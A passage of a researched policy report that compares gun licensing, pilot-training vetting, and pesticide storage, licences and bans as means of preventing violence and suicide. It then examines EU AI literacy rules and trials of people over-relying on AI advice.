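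That result is weaker than it sounds because only four states changed their required hours in a way the researchers could use, and all four cut them. Texas and Ohio shortened long courses to eight hours or less, and South Carolina and Missouri dropped the minimum altogether. Most shooting tests were also easy, and private instructors ran nearly all of them. The study shows that cutting the required hours for undemanding courses did no visible harm, but a demanding course with an independent examiner might work better.

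The one contrary finding comes from *Deregulation of public civilian gun carrying and violent crimes*, which reports that gun assaults rose in states that stopped requiring a permit to carry a hidden gun and had previously required live-fire training. But those states dropped the permit and the training requirement at the same time. Donohue and colleagues held the permit system fixed and changed only the required training hours, which better isolates the effect of training.

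A gun course might plausibly save lives by teaching safe storage, because a locked and unloaded gun is harder for a child or a suicidal teenager to use. About 61% of American gun owners have had formal training, and many courses cover storage. Yet Donohue and colleagues report that most surveys are inconclusive, with little evidence that trained owners store their guns more safely. Owners who choose a course may differ from those who don't, and people may tell an interviewer what they think is the right answer.

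Laws that require safe storage have much stronger evidence behind them. The military news site We Are The Mighty reports that RAND gives its highest rating to the evidence that such laws reduce firearm suicides, accidental shootings and firearm homicides among young people. The effect is clearest where the law punishes careless storage even if no child gets hold of the gun. Telling owners to lock up their guns without requiring it has shown little effect.

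### Refusal, delay and traceability

If the training course doesn't explain the effect of licensing, the remaining explanations are that licensing screens out dangerous buyers, makes people wait, or makes it riskier to buy a gun for somebody else. RAND's *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* explains that these effects are hard to separate because there are only 50 states, few of them change their laws, and the outcomes are rare. The most useful evidence therefore comes from laws that include only some parts of a licensing system.

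The obvious explanation for any benefit of licensing is that it refuses some applicants. Background checks without a licence test this directly, and the results have been disappointing. McCourt and colleagues found no consistent effect on deaths in Maryland and Pennsylvania, which extended checks to private sales in the 1990s. *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* compares permit requirements with point-of-sale checks across 48 states from 1976 to 2022. Firearm homicide was 18.3% lower with a permit requirement (interval 1.9% to 32% lower) and 3.7% higher with point-of-sale checks alone (interval 5.3% lower to 13.6% higher). States may have adopted permits when their homicide rates were already falling, which would exaggerate the difference.

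Charbonneau and colleagues studied armed robberies and assaults, which are far more common than killings, in five states that extended checks between 2013 and 2018. They found no clear change in either, but their intervals are wide. The one for armed robbery runs from roughly a third lower to a quarter higher, so the study can't rule out a useful benefit.

Background checks on gun buyers might fail for several reasons. In a 2019 survey, 22% of gun owners in states that required a check had bought their latest gun without one. Some people steal guns or get someone with a clean record to buy for them (a straw purchase). Others pass a check and later commit crimes, because past records predict future violence imperfectly. Studies of individuals suggest that refusing a purchase reduces later crime by the person refused, but many dangerous buyers never face a check.

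Licensing may screen out more of the people who should be refused, because applicants usually have to appear before the police, who search state records as well as the federal database. State records have better coverage of misdemeanour domestic violence, stalking and restraining orders.

Delay is a better explanation for the fall in suicides. Suicidal thoughts are often brief, and someone in crisis may have no record that would lead the police to refuse him. A wait of days or weeks gives the crisis time to pass. In 2020 RAND found moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce firearm suicides and total homicides, a higher rating than it gave the evidence on licensing and suicide. Waiting periods require no course or extra screening, so delay alone appears to save lives. Delay doesn't help someone who already owns a gun, which may be why the effects on suicide are modest.

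Traceability means that the police can connect a gun to its buyer. A buyer who has applied in person, and in many states given fingerprints, takes a greater risk by passing the gun to a criminal. Identity checks for AI users and occupational licences for pesticides rely partly on the same kind of accountability. Doucette and colleagues cite a survey of people with experience of Baltimore's illegal gun market, in which 40% said it had become harder to find a gun after Maryland's 2013 law. Respondents were anonymous and had no reason to make the state look good, but the survey recorded only their impressions of the market.

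Evidence from neighbouring states also favours this explanation. Guns used in crimes in strict states often come from states with looser laws. *Association of State-Level Firearm-Related Deaths With Firearm Laws in Neighboring States*, which covers 2000 to 2019, found that a permit requirement was associated with fewer gun deaths both in the state that had it and in nearby states. The requirement can reduce the supply of guns trafficked to nearby states, even though it doesn't refuse or delay buyers there.

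In 2012 Michigan stopped requiring a licence for purchases from dealers but still required one for private sales. Doucette and colleagues found no significant change in gunshot admissions after the change, and Oliphant and colleagues found none in partner killings. Dealer customers still went through the federal background check. In a national survey, 87% of people who bought from a dealer said they had undergone a check, compared with 23% of those who got a gun from a friend or acquaintance. The licence may therefore matter most for private sales, where there is otherwise little to stop a prohibited buyer. Hospital admissions reveal almost nothing about suicide, since about nine in ten people who attempt it with a gun die, so the Michigan findings aren't evidence against the benefits of delay.

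Delay and traceability fit the results better than refusal alone. Delay is probably more important for suicide, and traceability for homicide. Connecticut's eight-hour course is the part with the least evidence.

### Training people who mean harm

Screening will always miss some people who intend harm, and the course then trains them too. Training doesn't change their intentions and can make them more likely to succeed. With guns, the added danger is probably small because a beginner's course teaches little that an attacker couldn't learn elsewhere. The danger is greater when a lack of skill is what prevents an attack.

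All four men who flew the hijacked airliners on September 11, 2001 had trained at American flight schools and held American pilot certificates. Their lessons and tests had worked as intended, because they were meant only to make sure students could fly.

Congress then required foreign citizens to get clearance before they begin pilot training in the United States. The Transportation Security Administration now checks their identity, immigration status and fingerprints. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, reported that some foreigners had obtained American pilot certificates without going through these checks. Nobody knows how many attacks the system has prevented, because such attacks were extremely rare before 2001 and airlines strengthened their cockpit doors at about the same time, which may have done more to prevent them.

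Vetting can also miss dangerous people. In December 2019, a Saudi air force officer on a US military flight course shot and killed three sailors at a naval base in Pensacola, Florida. US investigators concluded that he had adopted extremist views by 2015, before he came to the US to train. He used a pistol, so his flight training did not help him carry out the attack, but years of military instruction had not changed his intentions.

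Research on veterans raises a similar worry. START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, compared American extremists who had served in the armed forces with those who had not, and found that military service was the strongest individual predictor of planning or carrying out an attack meant to cause mass casualties. This doesn't prove that military training explains the link. Veterans are mostly men, extremist groups may seek them out, and some of the plots failed. The comparison also covers only people who had already committed extremist crimes, which the vast majority of veterans never do.

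Defenders of training argue that a long course can also build professional norms and put students among instructors and colleagues who may notice something wrong and report it. In August 2001, staff at a Minnesota flight school became suspicious of Zacarias Moussaoui and contacted the FBI, which detained him on an immigration charge. He later pleaded guilty to conspiring with the September 11 hijackers. Most of the evidence for this argument is cases like his, and the hijackers' own instructors did not stop them.

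Short gun courses also teach norms, but those norms seem unlikely to make students report a troubled friend. Donohue and colleagues cite research that found few courses discuss suicide or domestic violence, while most encourage students to own guns, carry them and use them in self-defence.

Even in a profession with long training and strong norms, a warning has to reach someone who can act on it. In 2015 a co-pilot for the German airline Germanwings deliberately flew a passenger jet into the Alps, killing himself and 149 others. He had completed years of training and passed tests and medical checks. Doctors had judged him unfit to work shortly before the flight, but he hid this from the airline, and German confidentiality rules discouraged the doctors from reporting it.

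## Removing a hazardous product compared with managing its users

The three main ways to prevent suicides with farm pesticides are locking the products away at home, selling them only to licensed buyers, and banning the most dangerous ones. Few other harms allow a comparison of all three. Pesticides account for 14% to 20% of suicides worldwide, according to Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Long-term effectiveness of banning highly hazardous pesticides on suicide mortality*, and most of these deaths occur in Asia.

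Safety training like the Ugandan course is meant to prevent accidents, which are a small part of this problem. In one farming district of Sri Lanka, researchers recorded 1,252 cases of deliberate self-poisoning with pesticides over three years, and only 13 accidental or work-related cases that reached a hospital. These figures leave out milder poisonings like those the Ugandan farmers reported.

Self-poisoning in poorer countries is often impulsive. Rubbo, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing suicide by restricting access to Highly Hazardous Pesticides (HHPs)*, report that fewer than 5% of people who harm themselves later die by suicide. So a policy can save lives just by lowering u, the chance that an attempt is fatal.

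### Locked boxes in Sri Lankan villages

The World Health Organization, the pesticide industry and an international suicide prevention association promoted locked storage boxes for pesticides. Small pilot studies had shown that farmers liked them, but nobody had tested whether the boxes prevented poisonings.

*Effectiveness of household lockable pesticide storage to reduce pesticide self-poisoning* (Pearson, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial in 180 Sri Lankan villages with about 224,000 people. Researchers randomly chose 90 of the villages and gave a lockable container, which could be buried outdoors, to 20,457 households there that had recently farmed or kept pesticides. They checked after two weeks that households had installed it. After that, they mostly limited follow-up to posters and a reminder at farmers' meetings every six months, because a national programme could not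 afford repeated visits.

Over three years, the villages with boxes had 293.3 cases of pesticide self-poisoning per 100,000 person-years among people aged 14 and over, and the other villages had 318.0 (rate ratio 0.93, confidence interval 0.80 to 1.08). The boxes may have prevented up to a fifth of cases, or none at all, but the result rules out the one-third reduction the trial was designed to detect. Pesticide poisoning killed 47 people in the villages with boxes and 38 in the others (rate ratio 1.22, confidence interval 0.79 to 1.87), too few deaths to show a difference.

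Declining use of the boxes does not seem to explain the result. Pearson and colleagues found that the boxes worked no better in the first year than in the third. After three years, 53% of households in the villages with boxes said they locked pesticides away at least sometimes, compared with 5% elsewhere. Only 61% of households in the villages with boxes had any pesticides in store by then, so nearly nine in ten of those that did said they locked them up at least sometimes. If the boxes had prevented half of the cases in the households that used them, total cases would have fallen by about a quarter, but the trial's confidence interval excludes a fall that large.

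A locked pesticide box doesn't protect people who can get the key. Pearson and colleagues worried from the start that families would struggle to hide the key from one another, and an adult in crisis may be the person who holds it. This may be why American gun storage laws, which mainly keep guns from children and teenagers, have a better record. Boxes can also bring pesticides closer to people if farmers used to keep them in the fields. At the end of the trial, 61% of households in the villages with boxes stored pesticides, compared with 52% in the other villages, though the researchers found no sign that this raised the risk.

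Locked boxes also can't stop someone from buying a pesticide. *Vendor-based restrictions on pesticide sales to prevent pesticide self-poisoning* reports that up to 20% of people in South Asia who poison themselves with pesticides bought the product for that purpose. The researchers gave 28 shop staff two hours of training to recognise customers at risk, such as people who were drunk or who didn't farm. Three months later, 15 of them said they had refused to sell to such a customer, compared with three before the training. Staff also believed they had prevented at least seven suicide attempts. However, the pilot had no comparison group and relied on the staff's own accounts. Even if staff refused every customer who planned to self-poison, this would affect at most a fifth of cases, because most people use a product that is already within reach.

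### Licences for buyers

*Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 62 studies of restrictions on poisons in 26 countries. Three of the pesticide policies were occupational licences, which limit sales to people who need a product for their work.

Finland began requiring a licence for the insecticide parathion in 1960. Lim and colleagues generally compare the year before a policy with a year about five years after it. On that measure, Finland's rate of parathion suicides fell to 0.37 times its earlier level (interval 0.24 to 0.59). The overall suicide rate did not fall, but parathion had accounted for only about 8% of suicides. If everyone the licence stopped had died by another method, suicides by other methods would have risen by about 6%. The estimated change in suicides by other methods is a 1% rise,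 with an interval from an 8% fall to a 12% rise, so it is unclear from these data whether the licence reduced suicides overall.

Recorded deaths from the weedkiller paraquat rose after Britain and Ireland introduced similar licences for it. Britain required a licence for concentrated paraquat from 1972, and recorded paraquat suicides rose from between five and ten in 1971 to 30 in 1977. Ireland introduced its licence in 1975, and recorded paraquat suicides rose from seven in 1974 to 13 in 1976.

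These numbers are too small to support firm conclusions. The Irish rise could easily be chance. The British rise probably isn't, but paraquat was still fairly new and its use may have been growing, so deaths might have risen even faster without the licence. Rubbo and colleagues, summarising an earlier review by Gunnell and colleagues, note that pesticide suicides later fell in both England and Ireland.

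Other partial restrictions also have a mixed record. *National or population level interventions addressing the social determinants of mental health* cites the same earlier review as finding that measures short of a ban did not always reduce suicides. *Paraquat at 63*, a review of how countries have regulated the weedkiller, describes rules that required a prescription, a signature at purchase or application by a professional. Some countries began with such rules and later banned paraquat because deaths had not fallen. These cases may make restrictions look less effective than they are, since countries where restrictions had worked would have had less reason to ban paraquat.

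Lim and colleagues conclude that pesticide suicides fell more often after bans than after licences. The studies they found support this, but they cover only three licences, one of which was followed by a large fall. The comparison also mixes products, countries and decades, with the licences dating from 1960 to 1975 and the bans from 1984 to 2012.

### What happened after bans

The table shows the seven pesticide policies for which Lim and colleagues could calculate a before-and-after ratio.

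| Place | Policy | Suicides with pesticides (95% interval) | Suicides by other methods (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Licence, 1960 | 0.37 (0.24 to 0.59) | 1.01 (0.92 to 1.12) |
| Germany | Withdrawal, about 1984 | 0.42 (0.36 to 0.49) | 0.79 (0.78 to 0.81) |
| Bangladesh | Ban, 2000 | 0.69 (0.66 to 0.71) | not available |
| Crete | Withdrawal, 2003 | 0.86 (0.31 to 2.36) | 1.01 (0.61 to 1.68) |
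| Sri Lanka | Bans, 2008–2011 | 0.46 (0.43 to 0.49) | 0.98 (0.92 to 1.04) |
| South Korea | Ban, 2011–2012 | 0.51 (0.48 to 0.54) | 0.93 (0.91 to 0.95) |
| Inner Mongolia | Bans, 2011–2012 | 0.51 (0.44 to 0.59) | 1.03 (0.89 to 1.20) |

The largest fall followed Finland's licence, but the Finnish figure counts only deaths from parathion, while the others count deaths from all pesticides. The Finnish figure would therefore miss any deaths among people who switched to another pesticide, which the figures for bans would include. The intervals reflect only the number of deaths and don't allow for the possibility that suicides were already falling.

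Crete is the exception among the bans. Pesticide suicides there went from 1.4 to 1.2 per 100,000, and the island had 37 suicides by any method in both 2002 and 2007. The interval is compatible with anything from a fall of two-thirds to a doubling, so this result is weak evidence on whether the withdrawal worked.

Sri Lanka has the longest record of pesticide bans. The government began banning the most toxic products in the 1980s. In the mid-1990s the country had one of the highest suicide rates in the world, at 47 per 100,000. It restricted more pesticides in 1995 and 1998, and in 2005 it had 3,772 fewer suicides than in 1995, a fall of 44%. Between 2008 and 2011, the government phased out three more, including paraquat, because they had caused many of the recent deaths.

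Knipe, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Suicide prevention through means restriction*, estimated the effect of this later round of bans by extending the 2001–2010 trend forward. In 2015, Sri Lanka had 937 fewer pesticide suicides than the trend predicted (interval 574 to 1,389) and 495 fewer suicides overall (191 to 828). Unemployment was gradually falling and health care was gradually improving, but Knipe and colleagues think neither change could have caused such an abrupt drop.

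After Sri Lanka banned highly hazardous pesticides, the main change was that patients who took pesticides were more likely to survive. Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues (2024), in *Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka*, studied 79,780 patients admitted to hospital for self-poisoning. After the bans, the share who had taken a pesticide fell by 18%, and the share of those patients who died fell by 67%. People still took pesticides, but the products in their homes and shops were less likely to kill them.

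South Korea stopped new sales of paraquat in November 2011 and banned it completely a year later, mainly because of concerns about its effects on the nervous system. Pesticide suicides fell from an average of 244 a month before the ban to 81 a month after it. This suggests the ban helped, but these suicides were already falling as people moved to cities and fewer worked on farms, so the ban's effect over many years is hard to measure.

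Allowing for that decline, Kim and colleagues estimate that the ban prevented 10,846 deaths over 12 years, or 48% of the deaths expected without it. The interval runs from 567 extra deaths to 29,715 prevented, because extending a trend for 12 years magnifies small errors in it. The short-term evidence is firmer. An earlier study found 37% fewer pesticide suicides in 2013 than the trend predicted, and in Kim and colleagues' analysis the decline was clearly steeper in the first three years, while shops and farms were using up old stock. South Korea also banned several toxic insecticides in December 2011, so the paraquat ban may not account for the whole effect.

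The average number of suicides by all methods was almost the same before the ban (1,120 a month) as after it (1,121). Kim and colleagues report that the overall trend improved after the ban, which is consistent with a real benefit, but pesticides were only one part of the country's suicide problem.

### How strong is the case for bans?

Rubbo and colleagues reviewed nine studies published since 2017, from six Asian countries. In all nine, pesticide suicides fell after a ban, by between 28% and 92%. The 92% is Japan's fall between 1985 and 2019, not adjusted for trends already under way. The 28% is a yearly rate of decline in South Korea from 2011 to 2014, which compounds to more than 60% over three years.

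Only one of the nine studies, of Taiwan's 2018 ban on importing and producing paraquat, had a low risk of bias throughout. It found 37% fewer pesticide suicides than expected in 2019 but no change in suicides overall. A second study added data for 2020 and found 7% fewer suicides overall. But paraquat had accounted for only about 5% of Taiwan's suicides, so the ban could have reduced the total by at most about 5%, even if nobody switched to another method. Chance or some other change must explain part of the 7%.

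The Chinese study in the review gives better evidence that bans can have an effect beyond existing trends. Pesticide suicides fell by 60.5% between 2006 and 2018. The rate was already falling in the most urbanised areas and did not fall any faster after the bans, but in the least urbanised areas it had been rising and began to fall after the bans of 2008 and 2016. We would expect this pattern if the bans were responsible, because people in the countryside are more likely to keep farm pesticides.

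To reduce deaths, a ban also has to cover the products that are causing them. Taiwan banned 36 pesticide formulations in the 1980s and 1990s but left paraquat on sale, and Rubbo and colleagues cite this as a case where bans did not reduce suicides. Lim and colleagues report that Taiwan's pesticide suicides fell by 67% between 1987 and 2010. Both accounts can be right if the long decline had other causes, such as a shrinking farm population.

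Much of this research comes from a small group, as does the research on American gun licences. Michael Eddleston of the Centre for Pesticide Suicide Prevention at the University of Edinburgh co-wrote the storage trial, the review by Rubbo and colleagues and both Sri Lankan studies of bans. But he and his colleagues published a clear null result for locked boxes, and Kim and colleagues are a separate team. In *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025) examined 20 reviews of suicide prevention policies and also concluded that bans seem to be the most effective kind of pesticide restriction. They rated Rubbo and colleagues' review as high quality, but that does not remove the bias in the studies it covers.

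### Switching to other methods

Lim and colleagues used 29 restrictions on pesticides, gases and medicines to test the usual objection to bans, that people will switch to another method. Suicides with the restricted product fell by a median of 1.18 per 100,000, and suicides by other methods fell by a median of 0.09. If every prevented death had occurred another way, suicides by other methods would have risen by about as much as suicides with the restricted product fell.

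This is good evidence against complete substitution and weaker evidence against partial substitution. Rates of other suicides rose and fell by several deaths per 100,000 for unrelated reasons, so a modest amount of switching could easily go undetected.

Most apparent cases of substitution involve domestic gas. From the 1950s onwards, many countries replaced household gas that contained carbon monoxide with safer gas, and gas suicides nearly disappeared in several of them. In eight countries, suicides by other methods then rose by 25% to 66%. In the Netherlands, which had the largest rise, gas suicides fell by 13.6 per million people between 1962 and 1973, while other suicides rose by about 34 per million. Even if everyone protected by the safer gas had died by another method, that would explain only 40% of the rise. For the rest, Lim and colleagues point to the spread of cars and of medicines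 that were dangerous in overdose.

In England and Wales, gas suicides fell by 85% between 1962–63 and 1970–71, and the overall suicide rate fell by a third. Suicides by other methods rose over the longer period that Lim and colleagues compare, so some people may have switched methods, but safer gas seems to have saved many lives.

In the pesticide cases, suicides by other methods stayed about the same in four of the places in the table and fell in Germany and South Korea. Suicides by one other method did rise sharply in South Korea, but Kim and colleagues date the start of that rise to August 2008, more than three years before the ban. The two methods also differed in the ages of those who died. More than half of those who died from pesticides were 65 or older, compared with 7% of those who died by the other method.

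Sri Lanka offers the best evidence of partial switching. The rate of suicides by other methods barely changed between 2011 and 2015, from 9.9 to 10.1 per 100,000. But Knipe and colleagues found that the rate should have fallen if earlier trends had continued, and that Sri Lanka had 394 more of these deaths in 2015 than expected. If all 394 were cases of switching, they would offset about 42% of the 937 pesticide deaths prevented, which would still leave a large net benefit. The 42% figure is probably close to an upper limit, since some of the 394 deaths may have had nothing to do with the bans.

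People may also switch from one pesticide to another, because farmers need something to replace the banned product. Weerasinghe, Pearson and colleagues (2020), in *Emerging pesticides responsible for suicide in rural Sri Lanka*, identified the product in 105 pesticide suicides between 2011 and 2016. Two insecticides still on sale accounted for 56% of these deaths, compared with 7% of pesticide suicides in an earlier study covering 2002 to 2008. Suicides kept falling nationally because the replacements were generally less dangerous than the banned products.

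A badly chosen ban can lead people to use a more dangerous product. In 2014, Sri Lanka withdrew another insecticide for health reasons unrelated to suicide, although it was less toxic than some of the alternatives. Weerasinghe and colleagues think suicides would have fallen faster if it had stayed on sale. Noghrehchi and colleagues found that bans on low-toxicity pesticides did not reduce self-poisoning, and that a larger share of patients died after the bans.

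### The cost to farmers

A ban takes a useful product from every farmer, including the great majority who would never misuse it. If a ban cut harvests or raised costs much, the poorest farmers would suffer most. The evidence so far suggests the losses have been small. Sri Lanka's average rice yields rose over the period Knipe and colleagues studied. Weerasinghe and colleagues cite studies from Sri Lanka, Bangladesh and South Korea that found no evidence of lower yields or higher costs after bans. Bonvoisin, Utyasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Suicide by pesticide poisoning in India*, also report that bans in several South Asian countries reduced suicides without affecting farm output.

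These findings are reassuring about national food supplies but less so about individual farmers. Better seed, irrigation or fertiliser can raise average yields enough to hide a small loss from a ban, and a national figure can hide losses on a minor crop. Many of the researchers who measured the benefits of bans also measured the costs, so independent work by agricultural economists would be useful.

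### When a ban beats a licence

A ban has a clear advantage when a licence would leave the product within reach of most people at risk. In the Sri Lankan trial area, 79% of households in the villages with boxes had recently farmed or kept pesticides. A licence for people who farm would have covered most of the population, and anyone living with a licensed farmer could still get at the product. Gun purchaser licences most likely reduce suicides by delaying access, but delay does not help when the product is already in the shed. Screening also adds little, since a farmer who will have a brief crisis next year is unlikely to have a record that would justify refusing him a licence today.

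How many more lives a ban saves than a licence depends on how many people at risk would still have access under the licence. Suppose a product causes 100 suicides a year, 60 of the people who die would still have had access to it under a licence, and 40% of those denied the product would die by another method. The licence keeps the product from 40 people and saves 24 lives, while the ban keeps it from all 100 and saves 60. Switching methods reduces the benefit of both policies by the same proportion, so it is not in itself a reason to prefer a licence. If only five of the 100 would have had access under a licence, the licence would save 57 lives, and the ban's extra three might not justify the cost to farmers.

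The ban's advantage also depends on what replaces the product. Licensed farmers can keep using the product they know, but after a ban they switch to the next best one. If that is nearly as toxic, people in farming households gain little protection. Regulators need to know which products are causing deaths and which ones farmers are likely to buy instead, and to keep checking after each ban.

A licence makes more sense when a few specialists need a product, nothing safer does the job, and they can keep it at a workplace rather than at home. At least one product in Sri Lanka partly fits this description. Of the two insecticides behind most of the recent deaths, one is the only insecticide the country's official guide recommends against a certain pest of cucumbers and related crops. Weerasinghe and colleagues want researchers to find a substitute before the government bans it. In the meantime,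 selling it only to growers of those crops would at least keep it out of most other households.

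## Training requirements for people who use AI systems

Since February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has required companies to address their staff's AI literacy. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills and knowledge that let people use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. Article 4 applies to providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and to deployers, which use AI systems in their work. It has almost none of the parts of a licensing regime, since it requires no test or screening and creates no licence that an authority could revoke.

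The EU AI Act originally required companies to do their best to give staff "a sufficient level" of AI literacy. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that text on 27 July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows both versions.

| | From February 2025 | From 27 July 2026 |
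|---|---|---|
| What companies must do | Try to ensure that staff are literate enough | Support staff in becoming more literate |
| Level staff must reach | "Sufficient" | None that the company has to guarantee |
| What public bodies must do | Nothing under this article | Help companies, publish examples and recommend common objectives |

The softer wording was a compromise. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the European Commission wanted to abolish the duty on companies and have governments encourage training instead, but the European Parliament insisted on keeping it. Companies originally had to aim for a result, but the new text requires only an effort. Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, expects companies to document their training and awareness programmes but not to certify anyone's competence. Neither version specifies the length or content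 of a course.

### Whom the rule covers and who enforces it

Article 4 covers employees and anyone else who operates an AI system on a company's behalf, such as a contractor. It also applies to companies outside the EU if people in the EU use what their AI systems produce.

The Act does not count private users as deployers, so nobody has to train them. A hospital has a duty to support the AI literacy of a nurse who asks a chatbot about a drug dose at work, but nobody has that duty when she asks the same question at home about her own child. Article 4 also creates no duty toward people affected by other people's use of AI, such as a job applicant whose CV an AI system ranks, although the Act's definition of AI literacy mentions them.

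National authorities began enforcing Article 4 on 2 August 2026, according to MuchSkills' *The EU just started enforcing AI Act Article 4* (2026), a vendor's blog post. The softer wording had by then been in force for six days, so they never enforced the stricter one. In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, enforces the article for most companies. Provimedia's *AI Literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act* (2026), another vendor's guide, advises companies to keep an internal record of their training. An inspector can easily check such a record but cannot easily fault what staff learned, because the law sets no level that anyone must reach.

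The Act has a stricter rule for high-risk AI, which includes certain systems used in hiring, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Under Article 26(2), companies that use these systems must have people with the right competence and training oversee them. The Omnibus postponed the start of this duty from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.

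American lawyers have a different kind of competence rule. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) summarises the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI as requiring lawyers to know the risks, verify everything the AI produces and supervise how others use it. The Boston Bar Association points out that the opinion creates no new duties, because lawyers already had to understand their tools and answer for whatever they file in court. American judges have also issued more than 100 orders on AI, ranging from bans on AI-written filings to mandatory disclosure.

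The American rule therefore applies to the finished work. A lawyer who cites an invented case in a court filing is responsible for it no matter how much training she has had, while a European employer can meet Article 4 even if its staff keep making the same mistakes.

### Trained doctors who followed wrong advice

Training can prevent accidents only if trained people make fewer mistakes with AI, and one of the most common mistakes is accepting a wrong answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The course covered what the models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output critically.

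The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the doctors saw ChatGPT's suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six cases. Doctors with unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those with flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the planted errors lowered scores on the other three by an average of about 28 points.

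Doctors lost 14 points when given bad advice, even after 20 hours of training. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. Untrained doctors might have lost just as much, or much more.

An earlier trial in Pakistan found that good advice helps trained doctors a great deal. LUMS, a university in Lahore, reports that 58 doctors took part, and that those with access to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, scored 71%, while those using conventional resources scored 43%. This trial didn't test training either. Its preprint, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, explains that all the participants had AI training before the comparison began. We would expect people who mostly follow the AI to gain a lot from good advice and lose a lot from bad advice.

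Long experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers had invented the suggestions and made them wrong unusually often, so real losses would probably be smaller. But if years of reading mammograms don't prevent this mistake, a general course on AI is unlikely to.

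### More caution without better judgement

People can accept wrong advice, which researchers call over-reliance, or reject correct advice, which they call under-reliance. Training that only makes people more suspicious will reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. To reduce both, training has to help people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports a small randomised trial that measured both mistakes. In the trial, 19 Estonian pupils in their final year of school received a text about how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it well, while another 17 received only a brief introduction. All 36 then worked on eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong.

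The trained pupils accepted 48.7% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 55.9% in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rejected 36.8% of the correct recommendations, compared with 19.1%, a statistically significant difference. Overall, the trained pupils made the right choice about ChatGPT's advice 57% of the time and the untrained pupils 62.5% of the time. The trial was too small to rule out a useful reduction in over-reliance. The pupils spent only about four minutes reading the text, and the researchers tested them straight afterwards.

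Pupils who rejected wrong advice often still didn't find the right answer. Across both groups, pupils rejected a wrong recommendation 69 times but solved the puzzle correctly in only 22 of those cases. AI literacy can make people doubt an answer, but they still need to know the subject to correct it.

Whether extra caution is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the Estonian differences are exact and an AI system gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them right, trained users would accept about seven fewer wrong answers but reject about 159 more right ones. The training would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did at least 22 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which is plausible for a drug dose but not for the first draft of an email. As AI systems become more accurate, general suspicion leads users to reject more right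 answers and catch fewer wrong ones.

Other experiments also changed how much people trusted AI without improving their judgement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several ways of presenting advice that was correct 75% of the time. With one interface, people followed more of the correct advice than with another (77.4% against 67.8%) but rejected less of the wrong advice (35.4% against 43.8%). Two image-classification experiments by Peters and Scharlau, described by the German research centre TRR 318, found that urging people to be sceptical of AI did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

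Some earlier experiments had better results. Puppart and Aru cite one in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, and another in which a reminder to verify the AI's information did the same. In a third, people relied less on wrong advice after reading that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data. That warning may have helped because people learned from it when to be suspicious. Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust ChatGPT differently from the simulated systems in earlier experiments.

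The Estonian trial gives little reason to expect that a compulsory pause would improve people's judgement. Pupils who took longer over wrong recommendations accepted fewer of them, but pupils who took longer over correct recommendations rejected more of them. These are only correlations, and pupils may have taken longer because they were already doubtful.

Training people to look for sources in AI answers could make them easier to mislead unless it also gets them to read the sources. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 doctors, whose accuracy rose from 70.8% without AI to 82.6% with it. Among doctors whose own answer was wrong, the share who adopted correct advice rose from 34% to 77% when the advice came with a supporting citation. But among doctors whose own answer was right, the share who kept it after receiving wrong advice fell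 from 92% to 35% when that advice carried a citation.

### Training that gave people practice

A French school workshop had better results than the Estonian text, perhaps because its pupils practised what it taught. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15, 76 of whom had attended the two-hour workshop. In the workshop, small groups predicted whether a prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, but they had left important information out of half of the prompts without telling the pupils.

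Trained pupils accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% in the control group, but both groups accepted good prompts about equally often. After an incomplete prompt, trained pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the control group. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answer was correct, and their final answers were modestly better. The training seems to have improved their judgement rather than made them more suspicious in general.

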